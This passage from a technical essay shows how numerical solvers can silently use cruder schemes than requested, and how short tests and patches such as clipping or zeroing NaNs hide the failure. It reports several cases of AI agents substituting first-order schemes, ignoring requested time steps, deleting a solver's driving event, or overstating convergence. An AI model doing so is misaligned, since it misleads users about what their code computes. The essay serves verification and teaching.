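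A standard repair adds an imaginary point beyond the end with the same value as u₁, which turns the first row into 2(u₀ − u₁)/Δx² = g. The repaired program is exact on this problem. In general, that row is only first-order accurate as a formula for the second derivative, yet the solution still converges at second order. The order of a boundary formula therefore doesn't directly determine the order of the solver, so a suspicious line is a reason to measure how fast the solution converges.

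This also happens in code written by specialists. *A high-performance elliptic solver for plasma boundary turbulence codes* (2025) reports second-order convergence when the program fixes the value at the inner boundary, but only first-order when it fixes the slope. The paper traces the loss to a lower-order formula for the flow through the boundary. Its four versions of the code, for different programming systems and processors, agreed to within 10⁻⁸, but such agreement can't reveal a lower-order formula that all the versions share.

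Some evidence suggests that models simplify boundary conditions. Qiu and colleagues list overly simple boundary conditions among the ways agents departed from the published method, and Fazliani and Udell attribute the worse results they got with an implicit solver partly to boundary treatment.

A low-order formula can also appear in the interior, in a term that the scheme's label doesn't cover. In Cheng and colleagues' Burgers programs, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash combined Crank–Nicolson for diffusion with a first-order upwind difference for the transport term. "Crank–Nicolson solver" accurately describes the diffusion part, but the whole solver is first-order in space. In one of Linghu and Wang's experiments, Codex, with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-sol, used first-order upwinding for problems that combine transport, diffusion and reaction. All 16 programs exceeded the 4% error limit on a 16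 × 16 grid, with errors of 5.7% to 7.9%. All of them passed on a 31 × 31 grid, with errors of 2.5% to 3.5%.

### Odd-looking code that is fine

Someone who has just learned these patterns will start to see them everywhere, and some sound schemes look guilty. The commonest is probably an implicit step with no iteration:

```
J = jac(t, y)
y = y + np.linalg.solve(I - h*J, h * f(t, y))
```

This is one Newton step for backward Euler, starting from the old value. Like the guess-based imitation, it evaluates f only at the known state and never checks convergence. Unlike the imitation, it uses a matrix that gives R(z) = 1 + z/(1 − z) = 1/(1 − z) on y' = λy, so it keeps backward Euler's full stability on linear problems. Numerical analysts call such schemes linearly implicit and choose them deliberately. *A structure-preserving implicit-explicit method for a hyperbolic approximation of fourth-order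 PDEs* (2026) presents solving exactly one linear system per time step as a feature. On a nonlinear problem, the results differ from those of a fully converged step. A user who specified a residual below 10⁻⁹ has therefore not received the requested scheme, but one who asked for "an implicit solver" has little reason to object.

Backward Euler can even appear without any solver call:

```
m = (m + h * source) / (1 + h * rate)
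```

If each unknown decays at its own rate and the equations aren't coupled, the matrix in an implicit step is diagonal, so solving the system takes only a division for each unknown. *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026), which models how learners forget, derives such a step for long gaps without practice. The step is stable and never produces negative mastery levels. A reader can recognise it in the code by the time step in the denominator.

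Lagged coefficients are more of a borderline case. If the conductivity depends on the temperature, a program can evaluate it at the old temperature and hold it fixed during a Crank–Nicolson step. Each step then needs one linear solve and no Newton iteration. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) has both a lagged and a Newton version for one diffusion problem in its solver collection, named `crank_nicolson_lagged` and `crank_nicolson_newton_tridiag`. Its solver audits include checking that the measured order matches the formal one.

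Lagging the coefficients can lower a scheme's order of accuracy by one. *Near-extremal gravitational collapse in 4+1 dimensions* (2026) uses Crank–Nicolson with lagged coefficients and states that the full scheme is in general first-order in time, though effectively second-order when the coefficients change slowly. Its convergence tests are consistent with this, since the same program converged with order 1.91 for one set of initial data and 1.11 for another. A user who asked for second order "on every term" should send such code back, and would know to do so if it came with a disclosure as plain as that paper's.

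Finally, a two-step method needs two past values, and at the start there is only one. BDF2, the second-order member of the BDF family, computes yₙ₊₁ from

(3yₙ₊₁ − 4yₙ + yₙ₋₁)/(2h) = f(tₙ₊₁, yₙ₊₁)

so its code often opens with a branch that looks like a substitution:

```
if self.y_prev is None:
    y_new = backward_euler_step(f, t, y, h)
else:
    y_new = bdf2_step(f, t, y, self.y_prev, h)
self.y_prev = y
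```

The program takes only one backward Euler step, which makes an error proportional to h², so the whole run stays second-order. Starting a multistep method with a one-step method is normal practice. *Implementation of multistep methods* starts a fourth-order explicit method with three steps of RK4. Using three explicit Euler steps there instead would leave an error proportional to h² and reduce the fourth-order method to second order.

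The branch is still worth checking, because the program may discard `y_prev` during the run. If it builds a new solver object for every output time, or clears the history whenever it changes the step size, the first branch runs again each time. A program that builds a new solver for every output time and takes only one step to reach each computes every value with backward Euler, even if its BDF2 formula is correct.

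## Why instability and stiffness do not show in short runs

Many users never read the code. They run the program for a few seconds and look at the curve, which often looks right even when the program uses explicit Euler instead of the implicit scheme they requested. Instability can take many steps to become visible, and the settings that make a test quick usually also make the instability milder. Four examples show how this happens.

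### Rounding error that needs 940 steps

Take the cooling rod without the radiation term, ∂u/∂t = α·∂²u/∂x², where α is the diffusivity. At every step, explicit Euler with central differences adds r·(uᵢ₊₁ − 2uᵢ + uᵢ₋₁) to each temperature uᵢ, where

r = αh/Δx²

Any temperature profile is a sum of waves, and the scheme multiplies each wave by its own growth factor. Harvey Mudd College's *Numerical Solution to Partial Differential Equations* derives the factor by substituting a wave e^(ikx) with wavenumber k. The values on either side of a point differ from it by factors of e^(ikΔx) and e^(−ikΔx), so one step multiplies the wave by

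R = 1 + r·(e^(ikΔx) − 2 + e^(−ikΔx)) = 1 − 4r·sin²(kΔx/2)

Long waves have R slightly below 1, so they decay slowly, as they should. The shortest wave on a fine grid is a sawtooth that changes sign from one point to the next. For this wave, the sin² term is almost 1, so R ≈ 1 − 4r. This stays between −1 and 1 only if r ≤ 1/2, which explains the stability limit given earlier.

Now suppose that r is 0.51, just 2% over the limit. The sawtooth's factor is −1.04. If the rod starts from a smooth profile such as sin(πx), the only sawtooth in the data comes from rounding error, roughly 10⁻¹⁶ in ordinary double precision. It reaches order one when 1.04ⁿ = 10¹⁶, so

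n = ln(10¹⁶)/ln(1.04) = 36.84/0.0392 ≈ 940 steps

After 200 steps the error is about 3 × 10⁻¹³, and no plot would show it. The same calculation for other values of r gives:

| r | Factor for the sawtooth | Error after 200 steps | Steps to reach order one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | −1.004 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | about 9,200 |
| 0.51 | −1.04 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 940 |
| 0.55 | −1.2 | 0.7 | 202 |
| 0.6 | −1.4 | 2 × 10¹³ | 110 |
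| 1 | −3 | 3 × 10⁷⁹ | 34 |

Teaching examples tend to come from the bottom of this table. One from Harvey Mudd College uses r = 1, where the curve is visibly wrong almost at once. Someone who expects instability to look like that will trust a 200-step run at r = 0.51, where the instability is not yet visible.

A NaN check wouldn't catch the problem for a long time either. The sawtooth has to grow from 10⁻¹⁶ to about 10³⁰⁸, the largest number double precision can hold, which takes about 19,000 steps. From around step 940 until then, the program's output is finite but wrong.

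The smooth starting profile, sin(πx), delays the failure longest, and people often choose it for a first test because they know the exact solution. A triangular profile on 100 cells has a kink at its peak, so it already contains the sawtooth at a size of about 2 × 10⁻⁴. With that start, the instability would dominate after about 220 steps.

A coarse grid can remove the instability altogether. With 10 cells between fixed ends, the shortest wave is slightly longer than a sawtooth, so the sin² term in its growth factor is 0.976 instead of 1. At r = 0.51 the growth factor is therefore −0.99, and the run is stable however long it lasts.

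### A finer grid with the same time step

Suppose the test uses 50 cells, α = 1 and h = 0.00016, so r = 0.4. The sawtooth's factor is −0.6, so rounding errors die out. The user then switches to 100 cells for the real computation but keeps the same time step. Halving Δx quadruples r to 1.6, and the factor becomes −5.4. Rounding error reaches order one in about 22 steps, at t = 0.0035, when the true peak temperature has fallen by only 3%.

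This failure is easy to see, but it comes after the program has passed its test. In the code, the warning sign is a time step typed in as a number:

```
dt = 1.6e-4                  # safe on the test grid only
dt = 0.4 * dx**2 / alpha     # follows the grid
```

The second line keeps r at 0.4 on every grid.

Quadrupling the material's diffusivity raises r as much as halving Δx does. Moving from a rod to a square plate with the same Δx and h changes the worst factor from 1 − 4r to 1 − 8r, because each point exchanges heat along two axes instead of one. At r = 0.4 that factor is −2.2, and the plate simulation fails after about 47 steps.

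Making the scheme slightly implicit raises the stability limit on r but does not remove it. With a weight λ on the new time level, the University of Arkansas formula is stable if λ ≥ ½(1 − 1/(2r)). A weight of 1% is enough at r = 0.51, but r = 1.6 requires about 34%. If the weight is at least 1/2, as in Crank–Nicolson, the formula is stable for any r. A user who asked for Crank–Nicolson and sees the program blow up on a finer grid therefore has good reason to suspect a substitution.

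### Stiffness that arrives late

In the heat equation, the stability limit is fixed once the user has chosen the grid and the material. In a nonlinear problem it can change during the run. The standard example is a set of chemical reactions published by H. H. Robertson in 1966, in which a substance A turns into C by way of a short-lived intermediate, B. If y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the concentrations of A, B and C, the equations are

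```
y₁' = −0.04·y₁ + 10⁴·y₂·y₃
y₂' =  0.04·y₁ − 10⁴·y₂·y₃ − 3·10⁷·y₂²
y₃' =  3·10⁷·y₂²
```

and the reaction starts from pure A, with y₁ = 1.

To find the fast rate, consider a small disturbance in y₂. Differentiating the second equation with respect to y₂ shows that the disturbance decays at the rate 10⁴·y₃ + 6·10⁷·y₂. Explicit Euler is stable while h is at most 2 divided by this rate. Hindmarsh and Serban (2021), in *Example Programs for cvode v5.7.0*, print accurate concentrations at a series of times, which give these limits:

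| Time | y₂ | y₃ | Fast rate | Largest stable h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.39 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0148 | 2,180 | 0.00092 |
| 4 | 2.24 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0945 | 2,289 | 0.00087 |
| 40 | 9.19 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.284 | 3,393 | 0.00059 |
| 400 | 3.22 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.549 | 5,688 | 0.00035 |
| 4,000 | 8.94 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.817 | 8,221 | 0.00024 |

At first the y₂ term supplies most of the rate. As C accumulates, the y₃ term takes over and pushes the rate towards 10,000.

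With h = 0.0005, explicit Euler is stable through t = 40 but unstable well before t = 400, because the rate passes 4,000, the most this step size allows, at about t = 81. A run to t = 40 already takes 80,000 steps, so few people would call it a short test, but it is short compared with the time the reaction needs.

Testing to t = 40 would also be a natural choice, because the problem was originally posed on that interval, according to the INdAM-Bari Test Set group's *Problem ROBER*. Alan Hindmarsh later found that many codes fail on much longer runs. If y₂ accidentally turns negative, it can then diverge to minus infinity.

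Such an error can be permanent because the three concentrations always add up to 1 and y₃ can never fall, since its rate of change is proportional to y₂². If numerical error pushes y₃ above 1, the other two must add up to less than zero from then on.

Implicit solvers can also fail on this problem. In the INdAM-Bari Test Set group's runs to t = 10¹¹, the implicit code DASSL failed at 26 of the 33 tolerance settings. The default interval in *hb1ode*, a MATLAB demonstration of the same problem, is the longest on which an older code, EPISODE, remains stable. But Hindmarsh and Serban's program, which uses implicit BDF with Newton's method, reached t = 4 × 10¹⁰ in 542 steps. Explicit Euler would need about 2 × 10¹⁴ steps, too many to be practical.

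When the explicit run crosses its limit, the first symptom is that y₂ starts to jump up and down. This is hard to see on a plot of all three concentrations, because y₂ is by then below 10⁻⁵ and lies flat on the axis. The jumps raise the average of y₂², which makes C form too quickly. For a while, the curves for A and C are wrong but still smooth.

The problem would not appear at all with easier parameters. If a tester replaced the constant 10⁴ with 10³, the fast rate would fall from about 2,190 to 1,000 during the run, and h = 0.0005 would be stable throughout.

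### Drift without a crash

An undamped oscillator, x'' = −ω²x, has λ = ±iω, so explicit Euler is unstable at every step size, as it was for plain advection. What the step size controls is the rate of growth, |R| = √(1 + (hω)²). With hω = 0.01, a step that divides each oscillation into about 628 parts, the amplitude grows like this:

| Steps | Oscillations | Amplitude (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|
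| 100 | 0.16 | 1.005 |
| 628 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 10,000 | 16 | 1.65 |
| 100,000 | 159 | 148 |

A 100-step test of explicit Euler covers a sixth of one oscillation, and the amplitude is off by only half a per cent. After 100,000 steps, or 159 oscillations, the amplitude is 148 times too large, but nothing overflows, so the program outputs it and ends normally. Reducing the step size reduces the growth rate only in proportion. Keeping the growth below 1% over the same 159 oscillations would take about 50 million steps.

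Springel attributes this kind of accumulating error to the scheme's lack of time symmetry: running it backwards doesn't retrace its steps. The lecture notes recommend the leapfrog scheme for such problems. In code, the two can differ by the order of two lines:

```
# explicit Euler                 # leapfrog
a = -w**2 * x                    v = v + h * (-w**2 * x)
x = x + h * v                    x = x + h * v
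v = v + h * a
```

Explicit Euler updates x using the old velocity, while leapfrog uses the new one, which it treats as the velocity halfway through the step. Both methods evaluate the force once per step. At hω = 0.01, leapfrog's energy error stays within about 0.0025% however long the run lasts. In Springel's example of a planet orbiting a star, even fourth-order Runge–Kutta slowly drifts in energy, while leapfrog doesn't.

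With some damping, explicit Euler is stable when hω ≤ 2ζ, where ζ is the damping ratio (0 for none, 1 for just enough to stop the oscillation). A test with ζ = 0.02 and hω = 0.01 meets this condition and decays, as it should. A real structure with ζ = 0.002 at the same hω does not meet it. Its oscillation should decay to 0.14 of its starting amplitude after 100,000 steps, but the program makes it grow by a factor of 20.

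Molecular simulations have a related problem. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) discusses an agent that ignores a requested time step of 2 femtoseconds. Using 1 femtosecond only wastes computation, but using 3 femtoseconds corrupts the thermodynamics without crashing the run.

### Why a quick test is usually a mild one

In all four failures, an error of initial size e grows to e·|R|ⁿ after n steps. A longer run increases n, and a finer grid or harder parameters increase |R|.

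Two of the four cases, the rod at r = 0.51 and the undamped oscillator, were unstable from the first step, but the test ended before the instability was visible. The other two, the refined rod and Robertson's reaction, were stable during the test and crossed the stability limit later. A longer test would have revealed the instability in the first two cases but not in the refined rod, because the coarse grid at r = 0.4 stays stable however long it runs.

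People who want a fast test tend to choose few steps, a coarse grid and gentle parameters. Each choice shortens the run but also makes instability harder to see. For an explicit scheme on a stiff problem, these effects are linked, because a tight stability limit makes the full run slow.

The textbook section *Implementation of multistep methods* distinguishes two limits. As the step size h goes to zero, a fourth-order explicit scheme performs better than a second-order implicit one. If h stays fixed and time goes to infinity, the implicit scheme performs better on a stiff problem. A quick test with small steps resembles the first limit, while many production runs resemble the second.

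AI agents also work under pressure to test quickly. The pipeline built by Du and colleagues includes a fine-grid run but limits each run to 120 seconds, which may be too short to reveal slowly growing instability or stiffness that appears late.

In molecular simulations run by AI agents, too, a successful start is weak evidence of a successful run. *MDGYM* (2026) is a benchmark that uses two standard simulation packages. In one of them, GROMACS, Claude Code started 70 runs, of which 33 reached the production stage. Codex started 55, of which 15 reached that stage. *MDGYM* attributes such failures to physical settings, like temperature and pressure control, that determine whether a simulation remains stable. The counts cover every kind of failure, so they don't measure numerical instability alone.

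### Patches that hide the failure

When a long run does blow up, the proper fix is a stable scheme or a smaller step. Several other changes also stop the blow-up, but they can leave a smooth, wrong answer.

Clipping values to a fixed range can hide instability. Suppose the program for the refined rod, with r = 1.6, keeps every temperature between 0 and 1, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reaction–diffusion program did with its values. Once the sawtooth has grown, neighbouring points alternate between 0 and 1. A point at 1 between two zeros becomes 1 + 1.6·(0 − 2) = −2.2, which the clip raises to 0. A point at 0 between two ones becomes 3.2, which the clip lowers to 1. The zeros and ones therefore swap at every step, indefinitely. A plot of the temperature along the rod would show the alternating values, but the average temperature would stay at 0.5, even when the real rod has cooled almost to zero.

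Experts also clip values, which can introduce errors that do not show in plots. *Impact of numerical choices on water conservation in the E3SM Atmosphere Model* (Zhang, Rasch and colleagues, 2018) traces the spurious creation of water in a climate model mainly to a step that reset negative water concentrations to zero. The negative values came from the way the model combined its air-flow and cloud calculations, not from a crude scheme. The total error was only 0.1–0.14% of global rainfall, but that is equivalent to 11–16 cm of sea-level rise per century, close to the 17–20 cm observed in the twentieth century. Combining the calculations differently cut the error by a factor of about 50 at the model's standard resolution.

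Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *On the integration return and output times*, a set of notes for users of its solvers, says that the function computing the derivatives should never overwrite a negative value in the solution, because doing so can cause instability. It recommends tightening the absolute tolerance, or having the function report an error so that the solver retries with a smaller step. Removing tiny negative values from a plot or table is harmless, since the solver's numbers don't change.

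Replacing invalid numbers with zero can make a failed run look correct. The simulation of the refined rod needs 6,250 steps to reach t = 1 but overflows after about 440, and NaN values then spread through the whole rod. If the program runs `u[~np.isfinite(u)] = 0` before plotting, the final temperature is a flat line at zero. The correct plot looks the same, because the true peak at t = 1 is only 0.00005.

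Even without such a line, a NaN doesn't necessarily stop the run. *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (2026) describes a 542-line solver, written by the model Qwen 3.8, that tried to solve a system of equations with no unique solution. The solver produced a NaN voltage but ended with exit code 0, which signals success, so a script that checks only the exit code would have accepted the result.

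**Added damping.** A sawtooth is easy to remove with a smoothing line after each step:

```
u[1:-1] = (u[:-2] + 2*u[1:-1] + u[2:]) / 4
```

On a sawtooth this gives (−1 + 2 − 1)/4 = 0, so the instability at r = 0.51 disappears. But the line is the same as adding a quarter of uᵢ₊₁ − 2uᵢ + uᵢ₋₁ to each point, which is extra diffusion. The rod now cools as if r were 0.76, which is equivalent to a diffusivity 49% too high. At t = 0.1 the curve is smooth, but its peak is 0.23 instead of 0.37. Refining the grid with r held at 0.51 leads to the same wrong answer.

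*False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) reports a case where suppressing an artefact made the result worse. Chiang and He used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to model graphene growing in a furnace. A wrong formula for how the gas carries methane along produced a slight dip in methane near the sample, which looked like a real chemical reaction. The repair removed the dip by effectively removing transport by the gas flow. This left a smooth field in which methane fell to 27% of its inlet value, which also looked like chemistry. The original fault was in the equation rather than the time scheme, but the repair, like the smoothing line, failed because it removed the symptom by changing the physics.

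Automatically reducing the time step is a valid way to stabilize an explicit scheme, but the rest of the program must account for the smaller step. Suppose the refined rod should run to t = 0.1 in 625 steps, and the program restarts with half the step whenever a temperature exceeds 10. The run fails at r = 1.6 and 0.8, then succeeds at 0.4. If the loop still runs for 625 steps, it stops at t = 0.025. The plot labelled t = 0.1 then shows a smooth curve with a peak of 0.78 instead of the correct 0.37.

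Even when the program reaches the right time, reducing the time step can hide a substitution. Du and colleagues' pipeline, for example, may adjust the time step up to six times after a fine-grid failure. That is good practice if the user asked for an explicit scheme, but if they asked for backward Euler, the smaller step removes the failure, which was the clue that the program doesn't contain it.

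A repair can also remove the computation. In *Reliability by Architecture*, Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026) describe an early version of their AI system for simulating underground carbon dioxide storage. While rewriting an input file to clear some warnings, the system deleted the event that drove the solver, and the simulator exited without taking a time step. The later version allows only small, local repairs to a file the user supplies, and accepts a result only if the run passes separate checks on the physics and on agreement with the request.

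Asking another model to check the output may not help once a patch is in place. In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models a solver's code, its equation, a description and its numerical output, and asked whether all four agreed. The models reported a disagreement in 88% of cases where the output came from a broken solver, 63% where the code itself was broken, and 47% where nothing was wrong. Berman and colleagues suggest that the models may have recognized the bad output by its numerical blow-up, which these patches remove.

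## Why a lower order of accuracy does not show at one resolution

A stable program can still contain a cruder scheme than the user requested. Its error may be small and may never grow, and a single run does not show how quickly that error would shrink with a smaller step.

In the earlier example, y' = −y with y(0) = 1, the exact answer at t = 1 is 0.367879. With h = 0.01, explicit Euler gives 0.366032, which is off by about 0.002, while RK4 is off by about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. On a plot ten centimetres high, the two curves are never more than a fifth of a millimetre apart, and both methods pass a test that allows an error of 1%.

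For explicit Euler, the errors from each step add up to about e⁻¹·h/2 at t = 1. For RK4, the growth factor first differs from e^z at the z⁵/120 term, so the total is about e⁻¹·h⁴/120.

| Scheme | Error at t = 1 | Steps to pass the 1% test | Steps for an error of 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | 0.18·h | 51 | about 18 million |
| Crank–Nicolson | 0.031·h² | 3 | about 1,750 |
| RK4 | 0.0031·h⁴ | 2 | 24 |

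At 100 steps, all three are well inside the 1% limit. A user who later needs eight decimals can get them with 96 evaluations of f using RK4, but would need 18 million using explicit Euler.

A second run with a different step size distinguishes the schemes. Halving h from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts explicit Euler's error from 0.0192 to 0.0094 and RK4's from 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.0 × 10⁻⁸. The base-2 logarithms of the error ratios, 1.03 and 4.06, are the measured orders. *Normal Equations and Discrete Energy Structures for High-Order Streamline Diffusion* (2026) reports measured orders of 1.0034 for backward Euler and 1.9986 for Crank–Nicolson in a test with no spatial error, close to the theoretical 1 and 2.

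### Two ways to refine a heat equation

With a PDE, the user has to choose how to shrink the time step and the grid spacing together, and one common choice hides the solver's order of accuracy in time.

Suppose the cooling rod has no radiation term, α = 1 and the starting shape sin(πx), which should decay at the rate π². Central differences make the decay slightly too slow and explicit Euler makes it slightly too fast:

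computed rate ≈ π² − π⁴Δx²/12 + π⁴h/2

The last term is the first-order error in time. But explicit Euler is stable only if h is at most Δx²/2, so most people who refine the grid keep r = h/Δx² fixed. Then h = rΔx², and the error in the rate becomes

π⁴Δx²·(r/2 − 1/12)

Halving Δx now quarters the whole error, and explicit Euler measures as second-order. Crank–Nicolson does the same on this path, because its time error is proportional to h² and soon becomes negligible. If h shrinks in proportion to Δx instead, the schemes come apart. These are the errors at the middle of the rod at t = 0.1, where the exact temperature is 0.3727:

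| Cells | Explicit Euler, h = 0.4Δx² | Crank–Nicolson, h = 0.4Δx² | Explicit Euler, h = Δx/10 | Backward Euler, h = Δx/10 | Crank–Nicolson, h = Δx/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0043 | 0.0030 | 0.016 | 0.020 | 0.0027 |
| 20 | 0.0011 | 0.00075 | roughly 1 | 0.0096 | 0.00068 |
| 40 | 0.00026 | 0.00019 | roughly 10³⁰ | 0.0047 | 0.00017 |
| Measured order | 2.0 | 2.0 | none | 1.0 | 2.0 |

In the first two columns, neither the order nor the size of the error distinguishes explicit Euler from Crank–Nicolson. In the last three, backward Euler measures as first-order, Crank–Nicolson as second-order, and explicit Euler is unstable. (With 10 cells the explicit run takes only ten steps, too few for the instability to show.)

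The first path can even make the cruder scheme look better. At r = 1/6 the bracket r/2 − 1/12 is zero, so the leading errors cancel and explicit Euler measures as fourth-order. With 10 cells, its error is then about 450 times smaller than Crank–Nicolson's at the same step. This cancellation is a well-known coincidence in the plain heat equation, and a source term would normally remove it.

Shrinking the time step h in proportion to Δx² is a legitimate way to measure the order of accuracy in space. *A global mass-preserving numerical method for low-Mach-number real-gas flows in closed systems* (2026) does this on grids from 16 to 256 cells per side to make the time errors insignificant, and claims only second-order accuracy in space from the result. If an assistant reports "second-order convergence confirmed" after the same kind of study, the result does not establish the order of the time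 scheme.

Even when the time step h is proportional to Δx, the measured order can depend on the starting grid and time step. In *Verification of Convergence Rates of Numerical Solutions for Parabolic Equations*, Jeong, Li and colleagues (2019) applied backward Euler to the Allen–Cahn equation, a model of two materials separating, and halved h and Δx together at each refinement. The measured order was 1.00 to 1.01 when they started from 64 cells and 80 time steps. It was 2.00 at every refinement when they started from 8 cells and 163,840 time steps, because the error from the coarse grid was much larger than the time error. For Crank–Nicolson, the measured order was about 2 from both starting points.

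The heat-equation results include an intermediate case, in which backward Euler with 100 cells and 512 steps gave a measured order of 1.70 on the first doubling, then 1.54, 1.37 and 1.23. Someone who stopped after the first doubling would probably round the order up to 2.

For transport problems, Bishnu, Petersen and Quaife (2021) show in *On the Spatial and Temporal Order of Convergence of Hyperbolic PDEs* that refining the grid at a fixed ratio of h to Δx eventually gives the lower of the spatial and temporal orders. A fourth-order spatial formula with explicit Euler therefore ends up first-order, if the combination is stable. However, a large spatial error can hide the time error until the grid is fine.

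A convergence study also measures only how fast the answers converge, and they may converge to the wrong value. *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* took a correct program for the electrical impedance of a heart catheter and planted five one-line bugs, one at a time. All five versions converged steadily under refinement. One of them insulated a boundary that should have been grounded, and its answer was only 0.2% off. In another program, written by Qwen 3.8, every unknown came out as zero, yet the reported impedance converged with a measured order of 1.2. Li and colleagues applied an even more lenient convergence test to model-written solvers, which requires only that successive differences shrink, however slowly.

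### Transport that spreads what it carries

First-order schemes for transport have an error that looks like physics. Let a quantity u move to the right at speed a:

∂u/∂t + a·∂u/∂x = 0

With C = ah/Δx, the fraction of a cell that the flow crosses in one step, the first-order upwind scheme reads

uᵢ(new) = uᵢ − C·(uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁)

To find its error, replace each difference by the first terms of its Taylor series. The time difference equals ∂u/∂t + (h/2)·∂²u/∂t², and the space difference equals ∂u/∂x − (Δx/2)·∂²u/∂x². To this accuracy the program therefore solves

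∂u/∂t + a·∂u/∂x = (aΔx/2)·∂²u/∂x² − (h/2)·∂²u/∂t²

A profile that moves at speed a satisfies ∂²u/∂t² = a²·∂²u/∂x², so the right-hand side becomes

(aΔx/2)·(1 − C)·∂²u/∂x²

This is a diffusion term, and its coefficient aΔx(1 − C)/2 is the scheme's artificial diffusion. For C above 1 the coefficient is negative, which amplifies every oscillation and makes the scheme unstable. At C = 1 it is zero, and the update becomes uᵢ(new) = uᵢ₋₁, which moves every value exactly one cell to the right, as the true solution does.

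A test run at C = 1 is therefore exact for any profile. Lax–Wendroff, a standard second-order scheme, reduces to the same shift there, so comparing the two at that setting shows no difference. Away from C = 1 the difference is large. Suppose a bell-shaped pulse of height 1 and standard deviation 0.05 travels one unit of distance at speed 1. Diffusion with coefficient D adds 2Dt to the square of the width, which gives these peaks:

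| Δx | C | Artificial diffusion | Final peak (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.0005 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.58 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0045 | 0.47 |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.00125 | 0.71 |
| 0.0025 | 0.5 | 0.000625 | 0.82 |

The output is a smooth pulse that arrives on time and is lower and wider than it started, as a user might expect of a pollutant in a river. The speed of a real flow varies from place to place, so even a well-chosen step gives C = 1 only where the flow is fastest.

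On a fixed grid, a smaller time step makes the result worse. Bishnu and colleagues showed this with a sine wave on 256 cells, where a step of 0.0001 gave a larger error than a step 20 times as long. By the formula, the wave loses about 7% of its height with the short step and 4% with the long one. A user who checks the program by shortening the step will see the answer move further from the correct one.

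An upwind term made the Burgers programs described earlier first-order in space, and it had the same effect on the reference solver in *FrFNO* (2026). That solver had a measured spatial order of 2.000 with diffusion alone, but its order tended to 1 once first-order upwind transport was added.

### Too few points per wavelength

For a requested spectral method, the usual stand-in is a central difference, and what matters is how many grid points each wave gets. The factor met earlier, sin(kΔx)/(kΔx), is the ratio of the central-difference derivative to the true one. Daszuta (2023), in *Spectrally-tuned compact finite-difference schemes with domain decomposition and applications to numerical relativity*, uses the same kind of comparison, between the wavenumber a formula effectively applies and the true one, to design better formulas. With N points per wavelength, kΔx is 2π/N:

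| Points per wavelength | Derivative too small by | Distance before a travelling wave is half a wavelength late |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10% | 5 wavelengths |
| 16 | 2.5% | 20 wavelengths |
| 32 | 0.6% | 78 wavelengths |

A Fourier method needs only slightly more than two points per wavelength.

The last column, which assumes exact time-stepping, shows why a short transport run looks fine. With 16 points per wavelength, a wave that has travelled one wavelength is late by only a fortieth of its length. Once it is half a wavelength late, its crests are where the troughs should be, but the plot still shows an undistorted wave at full height. *Fourier Analysis and Evaluation of DG, FD and Compact Difference Methods* (2018) notes that central formulas have no damping, only errors of speed.

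A simple test function can also hide the substitution. For a single sine wave across a grid of 64 points, the central difference gets the derivative wrong by 0.16% and passes a 1% test. In the real problem, a feature an eighth as long as that wave spans only 8 points, and its derivative is off by 10%.

Higher-order differences narrow the gap but do not close it. *Spatially-optimized finite-difference schemes for numerical dispersion suppression in seismic applications* (2021) gives a limit of 4.7 grid spacings per wavelength for a conventional sixth-order formula. The gap is wider in *Fast and Accurate Computation of Vertical Modes* (2019), which computes the natural wave shapes of a fluid whose density varies with depth. With 1,024 points, second-order differences gave 8 usable shapes and sixth-order differences gave up to 50. The second-order method produced about 10 good shapes in 100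 seconds, while the spectral methods produced about 100 in one second.

The order doesn't determine the size of the error, though. Daszuta tuned the coefficients of implicit difference formulas without changing the formal order, and the errors were at least ten times smaller than with standard differences. Users who received a second-order formula in place of a spectral method can't tell how much accuracy they lost without knowing which waves the solution contains.

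### A pulse between two steps

Losing adaptive step control can be just as invisible in a smooth test. Consider

y' = −y + cos t + p(t)

where p(t) is a brief injection at about t = 3. It is a bell-shaped pulse with a total of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.004, so y should jump by almost 1.

The first test leaves out the pulse. RK4 with a fixed step of 0.1 then has an error of order 10⁻⁶ at most, which seems accurate enough. With that step, RK4 evaluates the right-hand side only at multiples of 0.05. If the pulse peaks at t = 3.025, the nearest evaluations are at 3.00 and 3.05, more than six standard deviations away, where p is about 3 × 10⁻⁷. The program misses the injection and draws the same smooth curve as before. If the pulse peaks at t = 3.05 instead, two of the four evaluations in that step fall exactly on the peak, and y jumps by about 6.

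An adaptive solver would detect the pulse. With the second- and third-order pair from the first section and a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the steps near t = 3 are about 0.017 long, and the solver evaluates the right-hand side at the middle and ends of each step. At least one evaluation falls within about one standard deviation of the peak. The error estimate then rises from 10⁻⁶ to several tenths, so the solver rejects the step and retries with much smaller steps until it has followed the pulse.

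This works because the cosine keeps the steps short. If the solution had settled to a constant, the controller would have lengthened its steps and could have stepped over the pulse, as RK4 did. A user who knows that brief events occur should therefore also set a maximum step, which SciPy's `solve_ivp` accepts as `max_step`.

### When a correct scheme measures low

A low measured order is a reason to check the code, but it doesn't prove that a cruder scheme was substituted. Correct programs can lose order for several reasons, most of which come from the problem rather than the scheme. These losses largely disappear on a smooth problem with constant boundary values, but a scheme that is first-order in time still measures as first-order there.

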